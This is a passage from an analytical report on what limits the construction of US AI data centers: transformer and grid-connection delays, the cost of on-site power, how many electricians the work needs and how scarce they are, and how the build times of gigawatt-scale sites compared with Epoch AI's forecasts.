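New capacity also takes time to build. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a Virginia plant that should be the country's largest for large transformers by 2028. Siemens Energy expects its first US plant for large transformers to start production in early 2027. Worldwide, manufacturers have announced at least 50 new or expanded plants, most of them due between 2025 and 2027, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection*. Suppliers in Linesight's survey expect this investment to ease the pressure somewhat in late 2026 and 2027.

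Besides factories, transformer production needs copper for the windings and a special magnetic steel for the cores. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only company that makes this steel in the United States, according to the National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. Any other supply has to be imported.

Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University modelled how these limits could affect the US grid. Shortages could begin in 2027 and become acute by 2030, with data centers responsible for up to two-thirds of the gap, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026), a preprint of the study, projects a 14.5 percent shortfall of transformers in 2030 if demand grows fast. The shortfall would rise to 25 percent if a trade disruption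 also cut the supply of materials, or fall to 5 percent if utilities monitored their transformers and loaded them more heavily when conditions allowed.

The forecast depends as much on demand as on supply. If demand grows only modestly, transformer supply is sufficient in the model, but the supply of other grid equipment still falls about 16 percent short. Any shortage may also affect data centers less than other customers, since Dvorkin expects the first deliveries to go to whoever pays the most.

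### Waiting for the grid connection

A data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid works take 5 to 10 years, according to Song and colleagues, who cite earlier publications for both ranges. Their own comparison of cities shows that the time from planning to grid connection varies widely. It is 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 years in Virginia, London and Frankfurt, 5 years in Atlanta, 2.5 years in Dallas and 2 years in Mumbai. The waits in Dallas and Mumbai are within the typical construction time for a data center.

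The developer first applies for a certain amount of power. The grid operator then studies whether its lines and substations could carry the extra load at the busiest time of the year. If not, the utility has to plan and build new ones. A new transmission line can need land and permits along its whole route, whereas the data center needs them for only one site.

Queues for grid connections make the wait longer. Grid operators traditionally handled applications in the order they arrived, so developers hurried to apply, sometimes for projects they might never build. In 2025, Britain began to prioritize projects that were ready to go ahead, and Germany and Texas did the same in 2026. Denmark and the Netherlands have stopped accepting new applications for now.

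A developer may get connected sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found room for 76 GW of new load on the existing US grid, about a tenth of the country's peak demand, if the new customers accepted very small cutbacks. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, published a plan in January 2026 to let large customers connect before it finishes the upgrades they need. Those that bring their own generation would face less risk of having their supply reduced.

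### Generating power on site

A data center that runs entirely on its own power, known as an *islanded* site, avoids the connection queue and the utility's construction work. Other sites use on-site power until the grid connection is ready, or keep it for hours when the grid is short of power. Since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator has required new data centers of about 10 MW or more to provide on-site or nearby generation.

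On-site power does not avoid the equipment shortage. A gas plant needs turbines, and The Next Web reports that GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, had a backlog of 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026. The plant's generators produce power at 13,000 to 19,000 volts, so the designs by Newkirk and colleagues include transformers to raise the voltage to 34,500 for distribution and others to lower it at the halls. The site also needs a gas supply, and backup when a turbine is out of service. These designs use diesel generators for backup.

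A solar site needs no turbines or fuel, but it needs about four acres of land per megawatt of panels and enough batteries to last through long cloudy spells. Those spells can matter more than average sunshine. Newkirk and colleagues find that electricity would cost $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at a site in Colorado and $0.61 at one in a foggy part of northern California, even though both get about the same amount of sun over a year.

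Solar panels and batteries produce DC, and chips use it, so an off-grid solar site can skip the conversion to AC and back. This lowers the lifetime cost of energy by 18 percent on average in the study's model. The saving is less certain in practice, because nobody has tested such a system at more than 100 MW, some of the safety equipment is not yet on the market, and most skilled workers know only AC systems.

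Grid power is usually cheaper. Small gas plants of 10 to 20 MW cost $0.25 to $0.30 per kilowatt-hour in the model, and costs fall toward grid prices as plants get larger. DC solar power in West Texas costs $0.27, compared with $0.055 for grid power in Houston. At $0.27 instead of the assumed $0.0834, the electricity bill for the gigawatt site in Epoch AI's second estimate would rise by about $1.3 billion a year, adding around 16 percent to the yearly cost of owning and running the site.

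### The cost of waiting for power

Newkirk and colleagues compare that extra cost with the value of starting sooner. Their main case is a site with 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and a peak load of about 131 MW. They place it at more than 4,000 locations across the continental United States and compare four sources of power: the grid, an islanded gas plant, and solar with batteries in an AC and a DC version. For each one they calculate:

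*speed-adjusted cost per kWh = (capital cost + operating cost + value of lost computing) ÷ energy delivered*

All amounts are discounted to the present at 7 percent a year. The value of lost computing is the number of GPU-hours that pass before the power is ready, multiplied by $2.40, the market price of renting an H100 for an hour.

Solar takes 24 months in the model. Gas takes about 48 months, because the turbines arrive after 36 months and builders need them for the last 30 percent of a 40-month job. A grid connection takes 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the region.

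The computing lost to a delay costs more than almost anything else. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, a year of computing on 100,000 GPUs is worth $2.1 billion. The site draws about 100 MW on average, or roughly 0.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so paying an extra $0.20 per kilowatt-hour would add less than $200 million a year. A one-year delay therefore costs about as much as paying that extra $0.20 for 12 years, before discounting.

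On energy cost alone, the grid is generally the cheapest option. Once the model includes lost computing, DC solar is cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid in the other 15 percent. If a gas plant takes three years instead of four, gas is cheapest in 35 percent of locations, DC solar in 55 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

These shares depend heavily on the price of a GPU-hour. The GPU-hour price at which DC solar and the grid cost the same has a median of $1.61, but it is below $1.00 in some sunny regions and above $4.00 in some cloudy ones. At $1.61 instead of $2.40 per GPU-hour, the grid would cost less than DC solar in about half of the locations.

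Newkirk and colleagues see $2.40 per GPU-hour as the minimum loss from delay, since a company that gets less value than that from its GPUs could rent them out. This is a good argument if the company already owns the GPUs. A developer that can wait to buy them until the power is ready loses less, because it avoids the cost of owning and running them in the meantime. If that cost were a third of the rent, the loss would be $1.60 per GPU-hour, almost exactly the median break-even price. The share could well be higher, given how much of a site's yearly cost comes from servers. Even at $1.60, a year of delay would cost as much as eight years of paying the extra $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, but the case for solar would hold much less generally.

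The waiting times are also uncertain. The grid figures come from power plants that applied to connect, and data centers may wait for longer or shorter periods. The model also leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, which may make the grid look cheaper than it is. On the other hand, it favors faster power sources by counting computing as lost only until the power is ready, although the building may not be. If the building takes 30 months, finishing a solar plant in 24 months instead of 30 adds no computing. The study does not cover gas engines, fuel cells or combinations of sources, and some developers can still rent gas turbines while the supply lasts.

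## Electricians: how many are needed and how fast the supply can grow

Installing this equipment takes roughly 3,000 to 6,000 *electrician-years* per gigawatt of IT power (one electrician-year is a year of full-time work by one person). That estimate is based mainly on headcounts at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The United States has about 821,000 electricians, and completing 10 GW a year there, a round number chosen for illustration, would occupy 4 to 7 percent of them.

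So far, high pay seems to have drawn enough electricians from other states and other kinds of construction. Recruiting them this way gets harder as data centers are built faster, because a new electrician takes four or five years to train.

### How many electricians a gigawatt takes

One way to estimate the work is to start from its cost:

*electrician-years per GW = (electrical cost per GW × labor share) ÷ yearly cost of one electrician*

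Electrical work costs about $6.2 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Most of that is equipment, so labor is probably 10 to 25 percent of the total, though published figures for the labor share are hard to find.

The median American electrician earned $63,190 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. Data center work often pays more. In northern Virginia, fully trained union electricians earn about $59.50 an hour, or more than $120,000 a year before overtime and benefits, Fore reports. Contractors also pay for insurance and often for travel, though apprentices cost less. A yearly cost to the contractor of $120,000 to $200,000 per worker seems reasonable.

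With a labor share of 15 percent and a yearly cost of $150,000 per electrician, the formula gives 6,200 electrician-years per gigawatt. The estimates range from 3,100 to 12,900, which is too wide for planning.

*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a far lower estimate, based on working hours rather than the labor share. It assumes 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt of AI data center. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 900 electrician-years per gigawatt. For all trades together, the study assumes about 5,000 person-years per gigawatt.

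The Abilene site suggests that both of these assumptions are too low. It had over 1,000 construction workers in January 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), and its developers planned for a peak of nearly 5,000 (Converge Digest). The actual peak was higher. Construction Owners quotes an estimate of about 6,000 workers, and w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* cites the developer's figure of 7,000 a day. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, a SemiAnalysis report by Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), puts the peak at over 9,000.

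The electrical contractor, Rosendin, had about 1,800 craft workers there at its peak, its president told Associated Construction Publications. Work began in late July 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two of the eight buildings became operational around November 1, 2026, bringing the site to 824 MW of IT power. (The trade magazine gives December 2027 for roughly the same capacity, but Oracle said in September 2026 that its customer already had six of the buildings.)

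Nobody has published the average size of the crew. If it averaged 60 percent of its peak over those 27 months, Rosendin's crew worked about 2,400 person-years, or 3,000 per gigawatt. Calculating from the whole workforce, which peaked at 9,000, gives a higher figure. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that electricians do 30 to 40 percent of the construction hours in a data center. If the whole workforce also averaged 60 percent of its peak, electricians worked 4,400 to 5,900 person-years per gigawatt.

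| Method | Main assumptions | Electrician-years per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Cost formula | Labor is 10 to 25% of electrical cost; $120,000 to $200,000 per worker | 3,100 to 12,900 |
| CSIS | 1,800 electrician-hours per MW | 900 |
| Rosendin's crew at Abilene | Peak of 1,800; average of 60% of peak for 27 months | About 3,000 |
| Whole workforce at Abilene | Peak of 9,000, of whom 30 to 40% are electricians; same average and duration | 4,400 to 5,900 |

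The two Abilene results may differ because other firms did some of the electrical work, such as the substation and the on-site gas plant. Rosendin also had much of its equipment assembled in a factory, whose workers aren't included in the site headcount. At $150,000 per electrician-year, 3,000 to 6,000 electrician-years would cost $450 million to $900 million, or 7 to 15 percent of the electrical budget. The labor share is therefore probably toward the low end of the assumed range.

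Meta's campus in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, provides a much vaguer check. According to IBEW, the local union branch wondered how to find 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for five to ten years, but stressed that nobody knew the real number. The utility is planning 2,600 MW of gas plants for the site. If all of that power goes to the campus, and facility power is 1.2 times IT power, the work would take 2,300 to 9,200 electrician-years per gigawatt of IT power.

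### The workforce and the figure of 81,000 a year

The 821,000 electricians include people who wire houses and maintain factories. About two-thirds work for electrical contractors and similar installation firms, and 7 percent are self-employed. Fore reports that about 20,000 electricians, or 2.4 percent of the total, are expected to retire each year, and that nearly 30 percent of union electricians are between 50 and 70.

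News articles often say, wrongly, that the United States is short of 81,000 electricians a year. Bisnow, a property news outlet, attributes this "shortage" figure to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Gadget Review's *Texas Data Centers Are Stealing Electricians From Homebuilders* instead gives the same number for electricians who "graduate annually", which is also wrong.

O*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends*, a page from a government-sponsored careers database, lists a projected average of 81,000 openings a year for electricians nationwide from 2024 to 2034. An opening is a job that an employer will want to fill, whether or not qualified people apply. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employment to grow from 818,700 to 896,100 over the same decade, or about 7,700 jobs a year. The other 73,000 openings a year, about 90 percent, would replace people who retire or change occupations.

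The figure is also out of date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, projects 72,700 openings a year for electricians from 2025 to 2035. Net growth accounts for about 7,600 of them.

That leaves about 65,000 replacements a year, far more than the 20,000 retirements. The two numbers come from different sources, but the gap suggests that most electricians who leave go to other jobs, including promotions. Some of them might stay or come back for better pay, which would help much sooner than training beginners.

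The Bureau's growth forecast doesn't set a limit on supply either. Zack Fritz, an economist at the Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association, told ENR (2024) that people should put little weight on these long projections. The forecast at the time had construction and extraction jobs growing 5.6 percent over ten years, after they had grown 22 percent in the previous decade.

### Evidence of scarcity

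The broadest evidence comes from a survey by the main US contractors' association and NCCER, a construction training body, in July and August 2026. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 58 percent of firms said data center projects had increased competition for skilled workers, 49 percent said the projects had raised wage pressure, and 36 percent said they had made jobs harder to fill.

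These percentages don't describe the whole construction industry, although Scripps News presents them that way. A total of 1,830 people answered at least part of the survey. The association gives two descriptions of the group behind the 58 percent: firms "reporting on those effects" and contractors that do data center work. Only 28 percent of respondents had worked on a data center in the past year, so the second description would limit the group to roughly 500 firms. The association also campaigns for training money and work visas, which a shortage helps to justify.

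Electricians are slightly harder to find than any other type of worker. Of the firms with openings for electricians, 81 percent had trouble filling them, compared with 76 percent for concrete workers. By some measures, the worker shortage has eased slightly. In 2026, 42 percent of firms said a shortage of workers had delayed a project, down from 45 percent a year earlier.

Pay is a better test of a shortage, because employers rarely pay more than they have to. Data center jobs pay about 32 percent more than other construction jobs, according to data from the hiring platform Skillit cited by Scripps News. *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more* (Paoli, December 2025) reports a similar premium. Bontigui and colleagues say that the developer Crusoe raised wages by 30 percent to attract people to Abilene. Part of the premium may reflect more experienced workers or remote locations.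 It also covers several trades, and could be higher for electricians alone.

The often-quoted 75 percent pay premium at data centers comes from one person, Scotty Wristen, who owns a small electrical firm in Abilene. He told The Texas Tribune that he could pay $20 an hour while the data centers paid $35, plus overtime and living expenses, and TechSpot converted the hourly rates into a percentage. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Wristen was telling CNBC that data centers paid at least triple what he could offer.

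Long hours may explain much of the difference. A worker paid $35 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, would earn $2,450 in a 60-hour week. A worker paid $20 an hour would earn $800 in a 40-hour week. The first worker's weekly pay would be about three times the second's, though the hourly rate is only 75 percent higher.

Electricians may not be equally scarce across the country. Ordinary building wages have risen slowly, which suggests that the pressure is strongest near large sites and in work that requires long hours.

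Gene Lantrip, who builds houses near Abilene, told The Texas Tribune that his houses took two months longer than before the data centers came. His electrical subcontractor had lost two lead workers and several helpers. IT之家's *美国 AI 巨头争抢熟练建筑工，有电气公司一天被挖走 42 人*, a Chinese news account of the CNBC report, says that another local firm lost 42 workers in one day. It also says that Lantrip is busier than ever because newcomers need housing. That extra demand may account for some of his delay.

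### Whether labor alone has delayed a large AI site

There seems to be no well-documented case of a shortage of electricians delaying a data center. The closest is a Bloomberg report, cited by Fore, that Oracle moved completion dates for some of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028, partly because of labor shortages. Oracle says its projects are on schedule. Voltgrid News notes that the CNBC report about Abilene named no project that was late by a specific number of months.

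Contractors regard electricians as a scheduling problem. Ben Burgett, who runs data center work at Gray Construction, told Bisnow that they are the "longest pole" on every project, but he didn't name a site that had opened late because of them. The 42 percent of firms that reported labor delays were describing all types of construction, and 29 percent also reported delays from electrical equipment.

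The lack of a clear case in which a labor shortage delayed a site is only weak evidence that labor doesn't matter. Companies rarely explain why a site is late, and most delays probably have several causes. A shortage can also go unnoticed when companies use overtime to stay on schedule, because the site then costs more instead of finishing late.

### Drawing workers from other construction

The strongest reason to doubt that a shortage of electricians will delay AI data centers is that data-center owners can outbid almost anyone for workers. At Abilene, Rosendin brought in craft workers from 37 states. Oxford Economics says that workers with specialized skills can double their pay by moving to data centers, and that this reduces capacity for other kinds of construction. Fortune (2026) reports that ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, sees the same effect on apartments, factories and health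 care buildings.

The workforce has also grown. Specialty contractors outside home building added 95,000 jobs between August 2024 and early 2026, Fortune reports, although these include plumbers, roofers and other trades. Weakness in other construction may free up more workers. In the contractors' survey, 55 percent of firms had at least one project other than a data center canceled, postponed or cut back in the previous six months, mostly because of rising costs or lack of financing.

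This process can support a lot of growth, but not indefinitely. On the estimate of 3,000 to 6,000 electrician-years per gigawatt, the share of American electricians who would be building data centers at different build rates is:

| Build rate (IT power) | Electricians needed | Share of the 2025 workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW a year | 30,000 to 60,000 | 4 to 7% |
| 20 GW a year | 60,000 to 120,000 | 7 to 15% |
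| 40 GW a year | 120,000 to 240,000 | 15 to 29% |

Going from 10 to 20 GW would draw electricians mainly from work on homes, offices and shops. At 40 GW, data centers would need up to 44 percent of the people who now work for electrical contractors. Pay would have to rise much further, and contractors would hire people with less relevant experience.

Data centers depend on some of the projects that compete with them for electricians. CSIS assumes that each megawatt of new power generation takes six person-years of skilled labor, slightly more than a megawatt of data center capacity. AI companies can get their sites built by drawing electricians away from homebuilding, but they gain much less if the electricians come from the power plants, substations and transmission lines that those sites will need.

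Bontigui and colleagues expect a national shortage of electricians to emerge in 2027 and to be worst in places such as Texas and Ohio. They account for workers moving between states but assume that the labor needed per gigawatt stays roughly constant. CSIS estimates that AI will require between 63,000 and 140,000 additional skilled workers across all trades by 2030. If Abilene is typical, the same amount of construction could require considerably more workers than that.

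### Training and licenses

Most electricians learn through an apprenticeship of four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work each year alongside classes. Someone who starts in late 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031.

Applications for commercial apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, according to contractors' association figures in Fore's article, and there were far fewer places than applicants. CSIS considers the lack of instructors the biggest limit on training. An electrician with data center experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 in the field, while teaching often pays $50,000 to $70,000. A specialized training center costs $5 million to $10 million.

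AI companies could easily afford to fund more training places for electricians. One month of idle IT hardware at a single gigawatt site costs $500 million, enough to pay for at least 50 training centers. Google has pledged $15 million to a partnership with an electrical training organization. More money could create more places, but it would not shorten the apprenticeship.

Apprentices do useful work long before they qualify. Wristen now hires teenagers straight from high school, and he says they make costly mistakes for the first four or five months. The supply of helpers can therefore grow within a year, but the number of experienced electricians who can supervise them grows more slowly.

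The union branch that covers northern Virginia has doubled its membership since 2018 to more than 14,700, growing about 9 percent a year. Some of the new members were probably already electricians elsewhere. An IBEW representative described the national market as the same group of people moving around the country for money.

Meta is trying a much shorter course, which lasts four weeks according to Business Report's summary of a New York Times article. Four 40-hour weeks are 160 hours, about 2 percent of the practical training in an apprenticeship. BIC Magazine's *Powering the digital future* describes a five-week version in Houston that takes about 20 people at a time and started its first group on November 2, 2026. The Houston course also covers carpentry, equipment operation and other trades.

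Such a course can prepare someone to carry materials, pull cable or assist an electrician, but it can't replace the experience needed to test switchgear or find a fault. Its capacity is also small so far, since one classroom running all year at the Houston pace would train about 200 people. IT之家 reports that the $115 million program has attracted thousands of people, which shows interest but not how many will finish, stay in the job and save electricians' time. No such results seem to be public yet.

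Unions and workers also have reason to be cautious about training too many people. The Abilene site needs thousands of builders but only about 300 permanent employees, according to Construction Owners. During the 2008 recession, nearly a quarter of the IBEW's construction members were out of work. If AI companies stop building, unions and workers could be left with the costs of expansion, as could transformer manufacturers.

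License transfers work faster. Since November 2025, Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there without repeating their tests. A union official told The Texas Tribune in 2026 that it was too early to see the effects. The policy can shorten the wait for one site, but it doesn't add electricians nationally. Immigration could, and CSIS recommends it as a short-term measure. Recent immigration enforcement has had the opposite effect, with 16 percent of surveyed contractors saying their subcontractors had lost workers.

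### Factory-built electrical rooms

A factory can assemble the switchgear, UPS units and other equipment for part of a data center into one large block, test it, and deliver it by truck. Crews then connect the block to the site's cables. The factory can do its work while crews are still pouring foundations, so less is left to do once the building is ready.

Developers already use factory prefabrication at scale. At Abilene, a Rosendin subsidiary built 60 percent of the electrical infrastructure in a factory, and Associated Construction Publications reports that this greatly reduced the labor needed on site. Neither company has published the number of hours saved.

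Bontigui and colleagues estimate that factory-built power rooms cut the total time for a 50 MW hall from 16.7 to 13 months and the cost by about 5 percent. Most of the time saved comes from installing the mechanical and electrical equipment in 2.5 months instead of 5.5. Bontigui and colleagues expect construction to take 36 percent less time when builders also use factory-made parts for the rest of the building. These figures are modelled, based partly on conversations with companies that sell or use the systems.

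Prefabrication can shorten the schedule without reducing labor, because some of the work moves to the factory and may still require trained electricians. One prefabrication shop in Frederick, Maryland, employs 120 members of the local electricians' union. But factory workers repeat the same tasks in a fixed place, which should make them faster and let employers train them for a narrower job. Factories can also open where electricians are easier to find. If prefabrication cut total electrician-years per gigawatt by a third, the same workforce could wire 50 percent more capacity each year.

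**Factory assembly has the best evidence of any method for stretching the supply of electricians.** Bontigui and colleagues track more than 1,000 sites that use some form of it, and they expect it to account for over 30 percent of operating capacity by the end of 2028. The total amount of labor it saves is still uncertain.

### AI guidance and robots

AI could also help by guiding less experienced workers. A helper with a camera and a headset might receive step-by-step instructions while the AI checks each connection, so that an electrician could supervise more people. If one electrician could direct three helpers instead of one, each crew could grow from two people to four. Output would less than double, because helpers work more slowly and make more mistakes than electricians. The benefit is still hypothetical, and published trials on data center sites are hard to find.

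Robots that do electrical installation are also mostly a future possibility. In the contractors' survey, 51 percent of respondents expected AI and robotics to have a positive effect on construction within five years, and 8 percent a negative one. These are forecasts by people who mostly don't make or test robots. Asked where AI would have the greatest effect in their own firms, 67 percent chose estimating and bidding, 66 percent document and contract review, and 62 percent scheduling and planning. Better schedules could reduce the time electricians spend waiting for parts or other crews, but electricians would still have to install the cables by hand.

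## How long large AI data centers take to build

The three largest AI data centers in the United States took 16 to 29 months to go from the first land clearing to a gigawatt of facility power. Each reached a gigawatt two to four months later than Epoch AI forecast in November 2025. The record for compute at a single site has still doubled about every seven months, because companies start new buildings long before they finish the old ones.

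### How Epoch AI measures build times

Epoch AI looks for three dates at each site. It dates the start of construction to the first satellite image or permit that shows land clearing or building work. It counts the site as operational when documents show a working electrical load, or when images show a finished building with its cooling and power equipment. The third date is when total facility power reaches 1 GW, even if crews are still working on other buildings.

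Satellite images show a building's roof but not the racks inside, so Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished. This allows time for interior work, rack installation and networking. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't in place by then, Epoch AI postpones the date until it is.

Recent buildings suggest that 150 days is optimistic. A satellite image from September 26, 2025 shows a complete roof on building 4 in Abilene, and Epoch AI estimates that the building began operating around May 23, 2026, 239 days later. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* covers a campus in Indiana where Amazon runs chips for the AI company Anthropic. Its dates imply waits of 227 days for building 11 and 178 days for building 16. The true waits could be longer, since the roofs may have been complete before the satellite images were taken.

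To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI usually counts the cooling units outside the buildings and measures their fans:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. For a Google building in Omaha, the model's estimate of the cooling capacity of seven towers was 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 1,000 MW could easily have 800 MW or 1,300 MW. If a site grows by 100 MW every two months, an error of 200 MW shifts the estimated date of its first gigawatt by four months.

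The dates have other sources of error. High-resolution images are sporadic, and clouds can obscure the lower-resolution satellite images taken about every three days. Which permits are published varies by local government. Some companies call a site operational when it starts to draw power, and others when the first computing cluster goes online. Because the evidence comes in snapshots, a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when Epoch AI first records it above 1 GW.

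These build times are also shorter than lead times. They are counted from when crews clear the land, so they leave out the months or years a developer spends buying land, getting permits, applying for a grid connection and ordering transformers. Epoch AI adds a planned site to its database only after construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely, so the database leaves out most projects that fail early.

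Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for data centers to reach 1 GW from the start of construction. The low end was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and it proved too optimistic. Epoch AI titled its November 2025 analysis "Build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be 2 years or less", and of the three largest sites, only Colossus 2 has so far reached 1 GW within two years.

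### How xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), became known for building quickly in 2024, when it filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 GPUs in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* roughly agrees. Work on the site began on April 24, 2024, and 100,000 H100-equivalents were running by September 2, 131 days later.

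xAI used a former Electrolux factory, so it did not have to put up a building. It also didn't wait for enough grid power. The factory stands next to a 1.1 GW gas power plant, and xAI had approval for 150 MW, according to Lockwood. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that the local grid couldn't supply all the power the GPUs needed, so the company brought in mobile generators.

Much of the permanent equipment came later. A second substation was almost connected in March 2025, and a third seems to have come into use that fall. xAI also replaced its original chillers with cooling towers. During that work, the site's estimated computing capacity fell by about a quarter, from 276,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025 to 209,000 in September, and did not recover until November. Starting early was still almost certainly worthwhile, because the site had been running for a year by then.

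The 122 days are therefore a good measure of how fast a company can fit out an existing building with temporary power, but not of how long it takes to build a gigawatt campus on empty land. The site had only 139 MW of IT power when it reached 100,000 GPUs, and doubling that took until February 2025.

Colossus 2 also began beside an existing building, with gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis figures showing that the site reached 200 MW in six months, compared with about 15 months for similar clusters built by other companies. The article added that the site could reach a gigawatt three months later. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the first 239 MW were running by October 19, 2025, almost eight months after land clearing. The site needed up to eight more months to pass a gigawatt,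 so the fast start was harder to repeat at a larger scale than the early pace suggested.

### The forecasts of November 2025 and what happened

Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. By late November 2026, three had probably done so, all behind schedule.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | When it passed 1 GW | Time from first clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
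| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | January 2026 | About March 23, 2026 | 25 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2026 | By June 15, 2026 | Up to 16 months |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, Georgia | March 2026 (borderline) | Not yet; about 0.9 GW | |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | Not yet; likely between January and July 2027 | |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | July 2026 | About November 1, 2026 | 29 months |

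*Calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, multiplied by its default ratios of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for the others. For Meta, the dates cover both ratios.*

The Abilene date is still an estimate because Oracle, which owns the chips there, gave no date in September for the last two buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the Fayetteville site at 636 MW of IT power and projects no further growth. That corresponds to about 890 MW of facility power, and the shortfall from a gigawatt could be measurement error.

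Meta's Prometheus campus is much further behind. To save time, Meta put some of the servers in aluminum structures covered with weatherproof fabric, which Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* describes as tents. Several of the tents were ready before the gas plants that will power them. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts the campus at only 471 MW of IT power at the end of August 2026. Epoch AI's June figures overestimated the site's progress, putting it at a world-record 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May. Its later timeline puts it at 419,000 for the same date.

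A delay of two to four months is large relative to these forecasts, which covered only the last stretch of a two-year project. In early November 2025, New Carlisle was forecast to need two or three more months to reach a gigawatt, and it took four and a half. Abilene needed about twelve months instead of eight. Colossus 2 may have taken twice as long as forecast. When a company says that a large site is three months from completion, five or six months is a safer assumption.

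The delay looks less serious when the five sites are added together. The forecasts implied at least 5 GW of facility power by the end of July 2026. The sites had about 4.4 GW by then, passed 5 GW around the end of October and reached about 6 GW by late November. Colossus 2 made up for some of the shortfall at Prometheus by growing well beyond 1 GW.

### Progress at OpenAI's Stargate sites

Abilene is the first of seven American sites in Stargate, a $500 billion program by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveyed all seven in April 2026 and found construction or land clearing at each. The table adds later news about Abilene and New Mexico.

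| Site | Planned facility power | Construction began | Last reported state | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Spring 2024 | Six of eight buildings delivered, the rest probably running (November 2026) | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Summer 2025 | Roofing on the first building (April 2026) | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Summer 2025 | Steel frame and roofing on the first building (March 2026) | Late 2028 |
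| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2025 | Structural work, no finished roofs (June 2026) | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2025 | Foundations (March 2026) | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Foundations (February 2026) | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 0.3 GW | Late 2025 | Some land cleared (February 2026) | Unknown |

Some early announcements were far more ambitious. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the Lordstown site was on track to operate in 2026, and that Lordstown and Milam County could together reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, by about March 2027. Five months later, satellite images of Lordstown showed no large data center under construction, and the town has since banned future ones. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* gave 2026 as the expected delivery date for the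 New Mexico campus. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* found nothing operational there and projected completion in 2028.

OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW and moved the added capacity to other locations. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site, so the change set back OpenAI's plans for Abilene more than it reduced total construction.

Even a close observer can misjudge how much of a site is running. Epoch AI first reported that Abilene had 0.6 GW in operation in April 2026, because four buildings looked complete. Days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which implied that only two buildings were running. Epoch AI then halved its figure to 0.3 GW of facility power.

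Five of the seven sites are projected to finish in the same quarter, the last of 2028, which suggests that the projections are rough. They allow about three years per site, which is longer than Abilene took and leaves some room for delay. However, several of these campuses are larger than Abilene, and at least two, in Shackelford County and Doña Ana County, depend on new gas plants.

A reliable national count of AI data centers delayed or canceled in 2026 is hard to find. The closest substitute is a Goldman Sachs forecast, cited in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026), that only 50 to 60 percent of planned data center capacity will open in the next two years. Plans often include projects without firm financing or power supply, and a site that opens six months late can miss the two-year window, so the forecast doesn't mean that nearly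 half of the sites under construction will fail.

### The argument that longer lead times will slow growth

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth in AI compute would soon slow, because larger investments take longer to pay off. They define lead time as the period between planning a new AI model and deploying it, which includes any construction that the model requires. Their estimates rise with the amount a company spends on compute:

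| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
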